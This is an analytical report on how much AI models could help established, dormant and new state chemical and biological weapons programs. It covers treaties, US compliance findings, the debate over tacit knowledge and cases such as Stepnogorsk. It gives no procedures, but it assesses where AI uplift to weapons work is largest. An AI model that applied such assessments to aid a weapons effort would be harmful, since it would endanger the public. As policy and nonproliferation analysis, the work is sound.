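# How much AI adds to established, dormant and new state weapons programs

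## What is a state weapons program, and which states are thought to have one?

A state chemical or biological weapons program is an organised effort by a government to obtain weapons that kill or injure by poison or disease. Such programs are secret and fairly rare. Artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now answer expert questions in chemistry and biology and work through long technical tasks. The same model could help one government a lot and another almost not at all, depending on what each already has. Russia inherited a vast weapons complex from the Soviet Union. Only scattered weapons, papers and people remained from Syria's chemical program after the Assad regime fell. Other governments would be starting with very little, or are cut off from foreign science.

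### Two treaties and one inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents, and of toxins (poisons made by living things), for hostile purposes. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, puts the membership at 189 states and identifies the treaty's chief weakness as the lack of independent inspections. Members exchange data each year in reports known as confidence-building measures, but this duty is politically rather than legally binding, and many members skip it.

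The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, is much stricter. Members must declare their weapons and production plants, destroy the weapons, and destroy the plants or convert them to peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. The convention has 193 members, according to *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* (2024), a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit. North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Fourteen members declared a total of 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. The conversions suggest how similar a weapons plant can be to an ordinary chemical works. Equipment, materials and skills that can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes are called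 dual-use.

The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons in July 2023. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the OPCW's task since then as preventing such weapons from re-emerging. States may also hold stockpiles they have not declared. Albania joined the convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003.

### What a program consists of

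The US government's working definition of a biological program is "a leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain biological agents for use, or potential use, as a weapon. The definition appears in the U.S. State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The department expects such an effort to include at least one of the following: research or testing, production facilities, training or plans for use, and use itself.

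A weapons program involves several jobs. Researchers choose an agent and study how it behaves. A production team makes it in quantity and to a constant standard. Testers find out whether the agent and device work together outside the laboratory, and soldiers or secret-service officers learn to deliver the weapon. Managers handle money, contracts and secrecy, and make sure the production team makes what the weapon designers need. Cross and Carus, two historians of these programs, define a biological weapon in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) as a payload together with a system for spreading it. By that definition, a government that has only a stock of pathogens does not yet have a weapon.

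The American definition depends on leaders' approval, but leaders have not always clearly approved the work. The SS worked on biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders. Rhodesia's political leaders were complicit in their country's program but carefully kept their distance from it. Cross and Carus find that in Britain, Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, influential scientific advisers pushed for programs with only vague notions of how an army would use the weapons, and that some programs looked for a military purpose only after they had begun. Technical advice, whether from a person or an AI, cannot supply a clear military purpose.

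### How large such programs have been

By Cross and Carus's count, only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programs since 1900. Seven ran them between the world wars, and the number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. After the Second World War, most belonged to intelligence and security services, which were interested in assassination. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have been able to spread biological agents on a large scale. The Soviet program, the source of the familiar picture of thousands of scientists in closed cities, was an anomaly. It employed tens of thousands of people, lasted more than six decades and probably produced effective munitions.

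These figures rest on the two authors' own research, some of it unpublished, and they leave out any program that was never discovered. Even so, they suggest that AI would typically be helping a group of a few dozen people, rather than a second Soviet complex, and that most earlier groups of this kind failed. A capable model could matter a great deal to such a group if the earlier ones failed for lack of good advice, but it might matter very little if they failed for other reasons.

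Chemical programs have advanced further than biological ones. The Arms Control Association lists declared stockpiles of about 40,000 tonnes in Russia, nearly 28,000 in the United States, about 1,300 in Syria (including precursor chemicals) and just over 1,000 in India. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, Syria used them in its civil war, and there is strong evidence that Egypt used them in Yemen in the 1960s. A finding about biological programs therefore does not necessarily apply to chemical ones.

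Cross and Carus conclude from their numbers that better technology does not by itself make governments want these weapons, because the number of state programs has fallen in recent decades even as biology has advanced enormously. They attribute the decline mainly to the weapons' poor military usefulness. This is a good argument against the idea that AI must set off an arms race. It is less useful for judging how much AI would help a government that has already decided to pursue these weapons, and Cross and Carus acknowledge that capabilities can shape intentions.

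### Established, dormant and new programs

An established program has working experts, records, facilities and testing experience. A dormant program has stopped but left behind some of its people, records, equipment or weapons. A new program, which some writers call nascent, is still being planned or has recently begun, and has no experienced team or tested weapon.

The labels summarize which of four things a program has: people, records, facilities, and experience of testing and delivery. A program can lose any one of them and keep the rest. People retire, emigrate or take other work. After the Soviet collapse, the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, a large American-funded effort, paid for civilian employment for thousands of former weapons scientists because they still had their weapons knowledge. A fire can destroy facilities in an afternoon. Records may survive after everyone who could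 read them properly is gone. In Syria in 2026, an OPCW team found thousands of pages of documents along with dozens of undeclared munitions, according to SpaceWar, a defence news site. Experience is the hardest to replace because much of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words.

Two dormant programs may thus have little in common, since one may have kept its scientists but lost its buildings, and the other the reverse. An AI model might make up for a missing adviser or help a newcomer understand an old archive, but it cannot replace a factory.

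### What the United States alleges, and what the accused governments reply

The U.S. State Department publishes the fullest public list of suspected programs. Its most recent known edition came out in April 2025 and covers 2024. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, since the Congressional Research Service's March 2026 briefing for Congress, *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict*, still cited the April 2025 reports. The department publishes its chemical findings in a companion report. The chemical findings below come from the Arms Control Association's summary of the previous year's edition (U.S. State Department, 2024), which has information up to the end of 2023.

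The department says firmly that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological program instead of dismantling it, maintains an offensive program today, and is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists once worked on viral weapons. It also finds that Russia breached the chemical treaty by poisoning Sergei Skripal and Aleksei Navalny, using riot control agents in Ukraine and submitting an incomplete declaration. President Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological program in 1992, but Russia's yearly reports under the BWC have since contained "nothing new to declare". Russia declared its chemical arsenal, and the OPCW announced in 2017 that the destruction was complete. Russia has accused the United States of biological weapons work in laboratories near Russia's borders, which the United States denies.

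The department assesses that North Korea has a dedicated national biological weapons program, with capabilities dating back to at least the 1960s, and can produce agents for military purposes. Analysts disagree about how developed the program is. North Korea has submitted only one report under the BWC, in 1990, in which it said it had nothing relevant to declare. It is also widely believed to hold a large stockpile of chemical weapons.

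The finding on China is weaker. The department assesses that China had an offensive program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. It lacks the information to tell whether China ever eliminated that program, and it is concerned about military research on toxins. China says it has never had an active biological weapons program. It did declare a small chemical program in 1997, which has since been dismantled, and the OPCW has carried out more than 500 inspections there. The department mentions AI only once in its biological findings, where it says China "probably is capable" of using publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. It does not estimate how much the tools would help.

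The department says that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and has found Iran in breach of the chemical treaty every year since 2018. Iran has publicly renounced both kinds of weapon. The department classes its biological finding as a "compliance concern", its term for a case where legal or factual doubt remains, rather than a violation. The Congressional Research Service briefing does not make this distinction when it refers to Iranian noncompliance with both treaties.

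The biological part of the 2025 report has no chapter on Syria, but the chemical finding was that Syria was non-compliant. The Assad government denied having a chemical program for years, then declared one in September 2013. The OPCW reported the declared stockpile destroyed by January 2016, but later investigations established that the government had kept using chemical weapons. The government that replaced Assad's has pledged to meet Syria's obligations and has begun to work with inspectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Issues for Syria's Chemical Weapons and Nuclear Weapons Programs*.

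All of these assessments come from one government with its own interests, and the public can see little of the material they are based on, because part of it is in classified annexes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* made this complaint about the 2020 edition, mostly in relation to nuclear matters. Some of the claims have outside support. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from March 2026, refers to Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals", although Britain is a close ally of the United States and hardly an independent check. The OPCW is a more independent source. The United States (2025) told the organisation's council in July that the OPCW had repeatedly confirmed chemical agents in munitions from the front lines in Ukraine. By this account, the OPCW confirmed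 that the agents were present, but it was the United States that attributed them to Russia.

The list has also changed over time, and not only because the programs themselves changed. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that the State Department's 2005 report named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria under the biological treaty. Cuba is no longer on the list. The department alleged in 2003 that Cuba had a limited offensive effort, but by 2010 it could not point to any prohibited activity there.

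### Why intelligence on these programs has often been wrong

Cuba is a mild example of a doubtful accusation. Before the 2003 invasion, the US government maintained that Iraq still had biological weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for them afterwards, concluded that Iraq had abandoned its program by 1996. In 1998 the United States bombed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which it said was a chemical weapons factory. Independent experts found no trace of weapons chemicals in the soil. Libya was accused for years of having a biological program, and in 2003 it promised to give one up. Inspectors then found no evidence that the program had existed, though Libya did have chemical weapons.

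Underestimates have been at least as serious. In the Second World War, the Allies overrated Germany's biological work but, Cross and Carus write, seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's, the only program to lead to large-scale use. Towards the end of the Cold War, American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet program. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council once called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the whole period.

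Biological weapons research looks almost exactly like civilian research, so satellites and intercepted purchases reveal little, and a small program may leave no visible trace. Large military programs are easier to detect because they involve special units, exercises and distinctive munitions. Analysts fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. They treat evidence that a government once wanted biological weapons as evidence that it still does, or they assume that a government able to make them wants them. Cross and Carus note that much is known about Taiwan's former nuclear weapons program, which was just as secret, but almost nothing about any biological program it may have had.

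This affects how programs are sorted into established, dormant and new. Buildings are the easiest of the four components to observe from outside, while the quality of a team and the state of its archive are among the hardest. An AI model would most plausibly help with people and records, so any estimate of what AI adds to a particular country's program depends on the components outsiders know least about. The list of states is also unsettled. For example, the United States has determined that Sudan used chemical weapons, Sudan has set up a committee to investigate, and in March 2026 Britain was still asking for the findings.

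### Where Iran belongs

Iran fits none of the three labels well. It began a chemical program during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, after Iraqi chemical attacks. Iran later admitted to a limited capability but denied ever having made it into weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What should be done about Iran's potential secret chemical and biological weapons* (2026) reports that declassified American intelligence assessments hold that Iran produced, stockpiled and used chemical agents, but the Arms Control Association knows of no credible allegation that Iran used any. It is therefore unclear whether Iran has experience of delivering chemical agents, and any experience it does have is some forty years old.

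Iran has large chemical, pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries. Researchers with military ties have published work on sedatives and nerve agents that is obviously relevant to weapons, though the stated aim of the nerve agent work was to add to the OPCW's knowledge. Many of the suspected facilities are now damaged or gone. Israeli and American strikes in 2025 and 2026 hit a research complex and two universities that Western governments and analysts link to such work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists doubts that anything short of radical regime change could remove the knowledge.

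Iran's chemical program is probably best described as dormant, although Washington believes some offensive work has continued. A lack of buildings and recent practice would limit a revived program well before a lack of advice did. It is not clear that Iran has a biological program at all. The U.S. State Department assesses that Iran keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate research into weapons production if its leaders ask for it, but says it does not know whether they have ordered that flexibility to be kept. Without such an order, Iran's work may not meet the American definition of a program. If the order came, the program would count as new, but its staff would be far better trained than that label suggests.

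### What it means for AI to add something

Cross and Carus quote researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who expect AI's usefulness to vary with the stage of the work, the actor and its existing capabilities, and the actor's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to judge, adapt and use outside knowledge. Comparing programs this way requires distinguishing two quantities, which an example from civilian life can illustrate.

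Suppose a health ministry wants a plan for reopening a disused vaccine plant. A team using one of the newest AI models takes six weeks to write it, while a similar team without AI takes ten. The four-week difference is the uplift, which is the measured gain in people's performance with AI over the same kind of people without it. But the ministry could have hired a retired engineer who used to run the plant, and with her help the team without AI would have finished in seven weeks. The model's marginal value is the one week it saves compared with the best help otherwise available. If the plant has to wait a year for new equipment whatever the plan looks like, finishing the plan a week earlier won't reopen the plant any sooner.

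The newest model in the example is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date. A sub-frontier model is at least some months behind. Sub-frontier models include the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, so a government can use one without depending on a foreign company. If the ministry has only a sub-frontier model and the team needs seven weeks with it, the uplift is still three weeks, but the marginal value is zero because the engineer would have helped just as much. A ministry in another country with the same plant and model, but no such engineer to call, would gain the full three weeks.

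## How much of a program's knowledge can be written down?

Language models learn largely from text and mostly answer in text, so what they can add to a weapons program depends on how much of the work people can put into words. Suppose the retired engineer from the vaccine plant writes a manual. If it contains everything she knows, the ministry can do without her, because an AI model with the manual could answer the same questions. But the model will lack whatever she left out because she forgot it or never noticed that she knew it.

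Researchers disagree about how much of the knowledge behind a biological weapons program can be written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026) argues that the main obstacles have been building up skill and fitting the parts of a program together, rather than access to information and technology. She says documents are of limited help with skill or with fitting the parts together. Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, argues that this view may create a false sense of security. They think that people can describe in words much of the skill that supposedly can't be written down, and that AI models already provide such descriptions.

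### Four kinds of knowledge

A restaurant kitchen contains all the kinds of knowledge in dispute. The recipes are explicit knowledge, written down in words and numbers that a rival could photocopy. The head cook also has personal tacit knowledge, gained through years of practice. For example, the cook can tell from the way a sauce moves in the pan that it is about to split, but would struggle to explain how.

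Communal knowledge is spread across a group, so no one person holds all of it. In a restaurant kitchen, the fish and the sauce reach the plate together because the cooks at different stations have learned one another's timing. If the crew scatters, that knowledge tends to disappear, even though each cook is as good as before. Organisational knowledge is held in the restaurant's routines and customs, such as what the lunch shift tells the evening shift, or whether a trainee dares to say that the oysters smell wrong. A new owner could keep every recipe and still ruin the restaurant by changing its customs.

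Each of these stores holds knowledge the others lack, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, so a program that has lost one may be unable to repeat its own earlier work, even with experts on staff.

Some personal tacit knowledge could in principle be put into words, but only after somebody has worked beside the skilled person and noticed what matters. Other skills rest on habits too deep or too complicated to describe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes this distinction from the sociologist Harry Collins in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), according to Philip Egert's review of the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

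A story from an interview with her, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, illustrates both. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western laboratories could not match, and Western scientists suspected them of making the figures up. After the Soviet collapse, a visiting scientist showed British colleagues the trick, which was to use oil from human skin to grease the thread that held the sapphire. The trick can be written in one sentence, but the British scientists had never come across it, and once they knew it they still needed about a year of practice to get the same results. A model that knew the trick would have spared them the years of disbelief, but it is much less clear that it would have spared them the year of practice.

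Skilled people are also poor judges of how much they know. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon, they first said that of course it could. She then asked them to go through the work stage by stage. They kept naming more skills and colleagues that the group would need, and concluded that it was not so simple.

### The Stepnogorsk transfer

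Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best-documented case is a Soviet production site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. A Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon sent the site samples and extensive step-by-step protocols, but the staff could not produce the weapon from them. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the procedure to their own plant, people and surroundings. The whole transfer took five years, apparently including those three, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Another plant received the protocols for a smallpox weapon and also could not produce it without the weapon's designers on site.

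The staff and equipment were probably not to blame. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes a privileged site with modern laboratories. The site invited leading biotechnologists and talented young scientists from Russia, and new staff could take special courses at the country's best institutes. It employed 350 people in 1984 and about 800 by 1991. Russia's help also went well beyond a visit, as core specialists and equipment moved to Stepnogorsk between 1984 and 1987 from a military institute in Sverdlovsk. That institute had curtailed its own work after an accidental release killed some 70 people in 1979. The Stepnogorsk team got its result in 1988.

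The same history weakens the case in one respect, because the five-year delay overlaps with the construction of a new complex. Construction at Stepnogorsk began in 1982, the director who led the research arrived at the end of 1983, and the five years counted from then end in 1988. Building, equipping and staffing the site would have taken some of that time whatever the protocols contained. The dates are also not entirely certain, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told her reviewers in 2016 that the site had completed the production process in the early 1980s.

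Even with that discount, Stepnogorsk is evidence that text alone does not convey all of a program's knowledge. Its staff had the designers' own instructions, which were better than any documents a model could have learned from public sources, and they still needed three years of adaptation. In conversation with the staff, a model could have suggested reasons for a failed trial and what to try next, which might have shortened that time. But it could not have supplied the changes that the designers made as they worked and never recorded.

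Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* also examined a former production facility in Kazakhstan. It concluded that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon, which also required the accumulated experience of the people who had worked there. The study is only partly independent support, because Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have worked closely together.

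### Why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI changes this

Her argument draws on more than one site. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, had already concluded from the American and Soviet programs that a state can gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail. In the Hear This Idea interview she describes Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s with accomplished civilian virologists. Even with weapons scientists from another institute to teach them, they spent their first five years learning weapons work. Veterans of the American program, which had no earlier experience to draw on, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough about the agents they worked with. These are recollections, but they come from people with no obvious reason to overstate how long they took.

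Ordinary science has the same problem on a smaller scale. A young researcher from Belgium spent about a year in a New York laboratory and learned one standard preparation. He could not repeat it back in Belgium, and his colleagues could only guess that something in the local supplies was different. He failed despite a full apprenticeship with a teacher who had shown him that the preparation was possible.

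Secrecy makes it harder for a weapons program to learn. Managers who fear discovery divide the work into compartments, so a scientist with a problem may not know that someone in the next building has solved it. They also appoint people they trust over people who know the subject, and AI models can do little about that. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and a dentist ran one of the South African program's facilities.

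Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a user without expertise cannot judge whether a model's advice is right, and recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-written protocols that a beginner would miss. This argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes, and most states can find a trained biologist to check the advice. Her stronger argument is that even faultless instructions are only explicit knowledge, and do not give the reader the manual skill to carry them out or the judgment to adapt them. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose and solve problems, though they would still have to test the solutions in the laboratory.

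### Earlier predictions that skill would stop mattering

AI is the latest of several technologies that forecasters have said would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces such claims to American intelligence statements of the mid-1980s. Analysts later made the same claim about DNA synthesis and then the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2008 an American commission warned of an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon, but no such biological attack occurred. Adalja (2015), who recalls the warning in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, writes that he had said much the same in countless lectures.

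A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 rested on the same belief about recipes. An American advisory board at first wanted the scientists to publish their conclusions without the methods, in case someone copied the work. It later reversed itself, and the Belfer Center at Harvard notes that the full papers were then published. Egert points out in the Eden and colleagues roundtable that one of these papers was eight pages long but took ten years of preparation and four of research. In 2015 the United States took the sceptical argument to the BWC. In a working paper on tacit knowledge for that year's meeting of experts, listed in the archive of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the American delegation urged members to agree on what the term means before they judge new technologies.

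This record counts only partly against the claims about AI. It shows that people who look only at a tool overrate it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions a former student who studied the machines that laboratories use to copy DNA and found that they automate only one step and leave people to deal with the problems they create. But the absence of attacks is poor evidence of difficulty, since Cross and Carus found that most governments lost interest in these weapons for military reasons. Users can also discuss a failed experiment with a model, which they could not do with earlier tools. Well before the present models existed, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argued in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, though only partly.

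### The case that words are enough

According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people cannot easily articulate it, so a skill stops being tacit once somebody has described it. They then divide technical work into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and ask whether a model could explain each one in words. If a model could explain every element, they see no reason to treat tacit knowledge as a barrier.

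Brent and McKelvey's main evidence is the case of the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb for his attack in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned from material on the internet, but he completed a long and demanding project, from first idea to finished device. His notes show that he had to choose between alternatives and work out why things had gone wrong, as well as follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey judge his work more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses. They also review earlier attempts to document such laboratory work in full. Finally, they questioned three AI models from 2024 about one virological task and found the guidance accurate.

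Part of this dispute is about what "tacit" means. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a skill as tacit if an expert could describe it but never has, because a newcomer can learn it only by working beside the expert. Brent and McKelvey would hardly call that skill tacit, since somebody could write it down. The difference matters in practice because a model can use what people have written, and infer a good deal from it, but has no access to what they could have written and didn't.

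A correct description of a skill also may not be enough to teach it. Nobody learns to swim just by reading an accurate account of how to do it. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues with the models measure only whether the account is correct. Only trials with real people can show whether a beginner who followed it would succeed.

But a better interpretation of Brent and McKelvey's argument is that text and persistence can take the place of an apprenticeship, and the swimming example does not rebut that claim. The bomber had no teacher and became skilled through his own attempts, guided by what he read. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that people acquire tacit skill by experiment. She disagrees with Brent and McKelvey about how long the learning takes without an experienced colleague, and whether it succeeds at all. These are also the questions that matter for a state, which can usually wait longer than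 an individual.

### Whether one bomb-maker tells us anything about a program

The Norwegian chose the materials, did the work and kept track of what had gone wrong himself, so he never had to hand anything over to someone else. A weapons program divides those jobs among specialists, and most of the problems at Stepnogorsk arose between groups. His success is therefore evidence about personal skill, but we can learn almost nothing from it about communal or organisational knowledge. It is also a single case, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar from written sources and gave up, so it shows that success is possible but not how common it is.

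The man in Brent and McKelvey's main example also worked with chemicals, so his case may be a better guide to chemical programs than to the biological ones they are writing about. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that chemical agents are more stable than living organisms and vary less with their surroundings, which suggests that written instructions for chemical work are easier to follow successfully in a new setting. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo fits this pattern. It released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

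Accounts of why the cult failed differ. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, says it had great wealth and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, and attributes the failure to their lack of experience with the particular steps. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they had no relevant expertise at all. An anonymous commenter on Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, objected that most bench work needs only steady hands and first-year college knowledge, and that the cult was freakishly incompetent. A single comment is weak evidence, but it is probably right about states. A government can hire people with ordinary laboratory skills, but it has much more trouble finding people who have made a weapon before, or a team that is used to working together.

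In some ways a state is better placed than the bomber, because it can pay for training and years of repeated trials. But it also faces coordination problems that he never had. Evidence about individuals can therefore lead analysts both to underestimate what a state's laboratories can do and to overestimate how well the state can organise the work.

### Whether secrecy explains the delay

The Soviet program was so badly organised that it may not be a fair test of what other programs could do. Two reviewers in the Eden and colleagues roundtable press this point. Alexander Montgomery wonders how a program with so many faults ever produced anything useful, and concludes that its failures with genetic engineering are weak evidence about whether the technique could work for someone else. Jacques Hymans asks how a program whose organisation was the opposite of what learning requires could have achieved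 as much as it did. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists room to escape interference from Moscow.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this. She replies that the security service and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility, and that South Africa's scientists had complete freedom from political control, a freedom their director used for personal gain. She thinks secrecy, fragmentation, politics and a failing economy acted together, and that a few able directors worked around them. This is plausible, but it gives no way to tell how much each factor contributed. Montgomery had asked for a table comparing the programs factor by factor, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the interactions were so complex that a table might oversimplify them.

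The evidence lets us roughly separate the effect of secrecy from other causes of delay. Secrecy explains the first part of the Stepnogorsk delay well, when staff had to rely on documents instead of colleagues. It explains the three years of adaptation much less well, because by then the colleagues were there. The American program, which ended in 1969 and had no treaty violation to hide, also suffered long delays when it moved work between sites. The Belgian researcher had no secrets to keep. Secrecy probably slowed the Soviet transfer, but an open program would still have had some delay.

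An AI model can help only marginally when a program is slow because its staff lack practice, but it may help a good deal more when the delay comes from rules that forbid people to consult each other. A scientist can ask the model a general question without revealing anything to a colleague. To answer questions about the program's own history, however, the model would need the program's records, and a security officer who has split the work into compartments would not want one system to hold them all.

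### What images and video change

Most of this argument concerns text, but models can now process images too, and a good deal of personal tacit knowledge is visual. A beginner who cannot describe what is wrong with a sample can photograph it, and the expert whose judgment the model has learned does not have to put it into words either. The Hear This Idea interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about an AI helper that checks by sight whether cells in a dish are healthy. Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture that judgment and thought a human would always be needed somewhere in the chain.

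This looks too strong as a general claim about machines. A model can learn to judge images if it has plenty of examples. Olvera writes that AI systems can already give feedback on laboratory work from live video, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. She limits her doubt to the present, when someone working without a mentor still faces a real barrier.

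Examples are likely to be scarce where a weapons program needs them most, because civilian laboratories produce many pictures of ordinary work, but pictures of weapons work are rare and mostly secret. Pictures also don't record what a worker feels by hand, and a photograph of a sample doesn't show that two teams have misunderstood each other. Automated laboratories do capture some of the skill that people cannot describe, but Olvera notes that the existing ones serve particular projects and that experts have to recalibrate them for each new kind of work. A program would therefore need people with weapons skills before it could automate those skills in this way.

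## Why do production, testing and delivery hold programs back?

A team that knows how to make a weapon still has to produce it in quantity, test it and deliver it. That work happens in factories and on test ranges, where an AI model can advise but can't do the work itself. The Cambridge researchers whom Cross and Carus quote think that AI could well help with design but that no program can avoid repeated testing in the real world. They call the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

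### What the later stages demand

Production, testing and delivery require a plant, a test site and reliable supplies, whereas early research needs little more than a few scientists and a laboratory. The later stages also depend on engineers, testers and soldiers who usually took no part in the research. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that each stage calls for different skills and exposes a biological agent to new surroundings and possible contamination. A mistake late in the process can therefore ruin months of good work.

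A late failure often sends the work back to an earlier stage. Suppose the vaccine plant's first full batch passes every check but loses its strength on the way to the clinics. The scientists then have to change the formula. The new formula behaves differently in the plant's equipment, so the engineers must repeat their trials before shipping a second batch. If each round takes four months, three failures add a year. A good adviser, human or AI, might find the cause after one failure instead of three. But the adviser can't make each round much shorter, because most of it is spent waiting for the plant to run and the vaccine to age.

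Secrecy makes testing and delivery more difficult, because outdoor tests and special military units are harder to hide than laboratory work. A state that fears discovery has a reason to test less, but it will then find its mistakes later.

A program also has to maintain its ability to produce weapons. According to Cross and Carus, countries have rarely stockpiled biological weapons. The large programs relied instead on reserve plants that would make and fill the weapons when the armed forces needed them. Such a plant has to work at short notice, perhaps after years of standing idle, with staff who have had little recent practice.

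### What the historical record shows

Only the American and Soviet biological programs are known to have achieved large-scale dissemination. Almost all the others that Cross and Carus studied were short-lived and had simple delivery systems. This doesn't show that production, testing or delivery held them back, because those stages come last, and a program that ends early for any reason will look as if it failed there. The Western programs had all ended by the close of the 1960s, and the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi ones ended by the 1990s, largely because of regime change. The security services' assassination programs didn't need a large production plant.

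The two programs that went furthest are better evidence. Both had plenty of money, staff and time, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that both at times ran into contamination problems they could not overcome, and both had agents that failed at intermediate stages. This suggests that the later stages are difficult in themselves, and not only for governments that are short of scientists. She does not count these failures or estimate how much delay they caused, though, and both programs eventually reached a large-scale capability. The failures seem to have closed off some lines of work and delayed others, rather than stopping either program. She also concludes in her book that developing biological weapons is in general slow and expensive, and rarely gives the expected results however much a government spends.

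Even a working weapon may not be much use to an army that has no plan for it. Cross and Carus note that so little is known about how the Soviet Union meant to use biological weapons in battle that historians doubt whether it had a doctrine.

Chemical programs have succeeded at production, testing and delivery more often, as the declared stockpiles and the wartime use by Iraq and Syria show. Production and delivery still require plants, supplies and trained people, but the record gives less reason to think that these stages would stop a state determined to build chemical weapons.

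### How export controls and inspections add to the difficulty

Governments have tried to make the later stages harder by controlling what a program can buy. The main forum for this is the Australia Group, which *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes as an informal group of 43 participants, including the European Union and all its members. The participants coordinate their export rules and keep common lists of dual-use materials, equipment, technology and software.

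Such controls are meant to deny a program what it needs, but they can also force it to assemble a system from several suppliers because it cannot buy a complete one from a single good supplier. The parts may not fit together or may suit the program's needs poorly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the staff then have to do further research and experiments to make everything work, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. This can cause a long delay, and the program may not advance at all if the staff cannot solve the problem.

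AI could weaken this effect somewhat, because part of the extra work is reading manuals and writing software to connect machines, and models are good at both. Even so, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a paper on automated chemistry, says that connecting instruments, procedures and data still takes substantial engineering. Civilian laboratories face this problem even though they can buy what they like. A model also cannot supply a part that nobody will sell. With or without AI, export controls matter less to a state whose own industry makes the equipment.

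Inspections can disrupt a program even when the inspectors find nothing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and the cult Aum Shinrikyo as cases which suggest that just expecting an inspection or police visit can be disruptive. Programs that expect one may halt work, move equipment, and destroy documents and part of their stock. Moving sets a program back because staff have to adapt the process to the new site, as at Stepnogorsk. Destroying documents also deprives the program of records that an AI model could have used. Digital records are easier to hide than paper ones, so a modern program might lose fewer of them.

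She uses these cases to argue for adding on-site inspections to the BWC. The argument is plausible, but it rests on three cases, and she does not estimate how long the interruptions lasted. The argument applies more clearly to chemical programs in CWC member states, where the OPCW already has the right to inspect.

### AI-run laboratories

Some analysts expect physical limits to matter less over time. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that laboratories, trained staff, special equipment and experimental testing are still barriers but are weakening, partly because suppliers screen poorly. The best evidence for a stronger version of this view comes from civilian laboratories where AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out. These machines can run trials day and night, which directly helps a program that is slow because it needs many trials.

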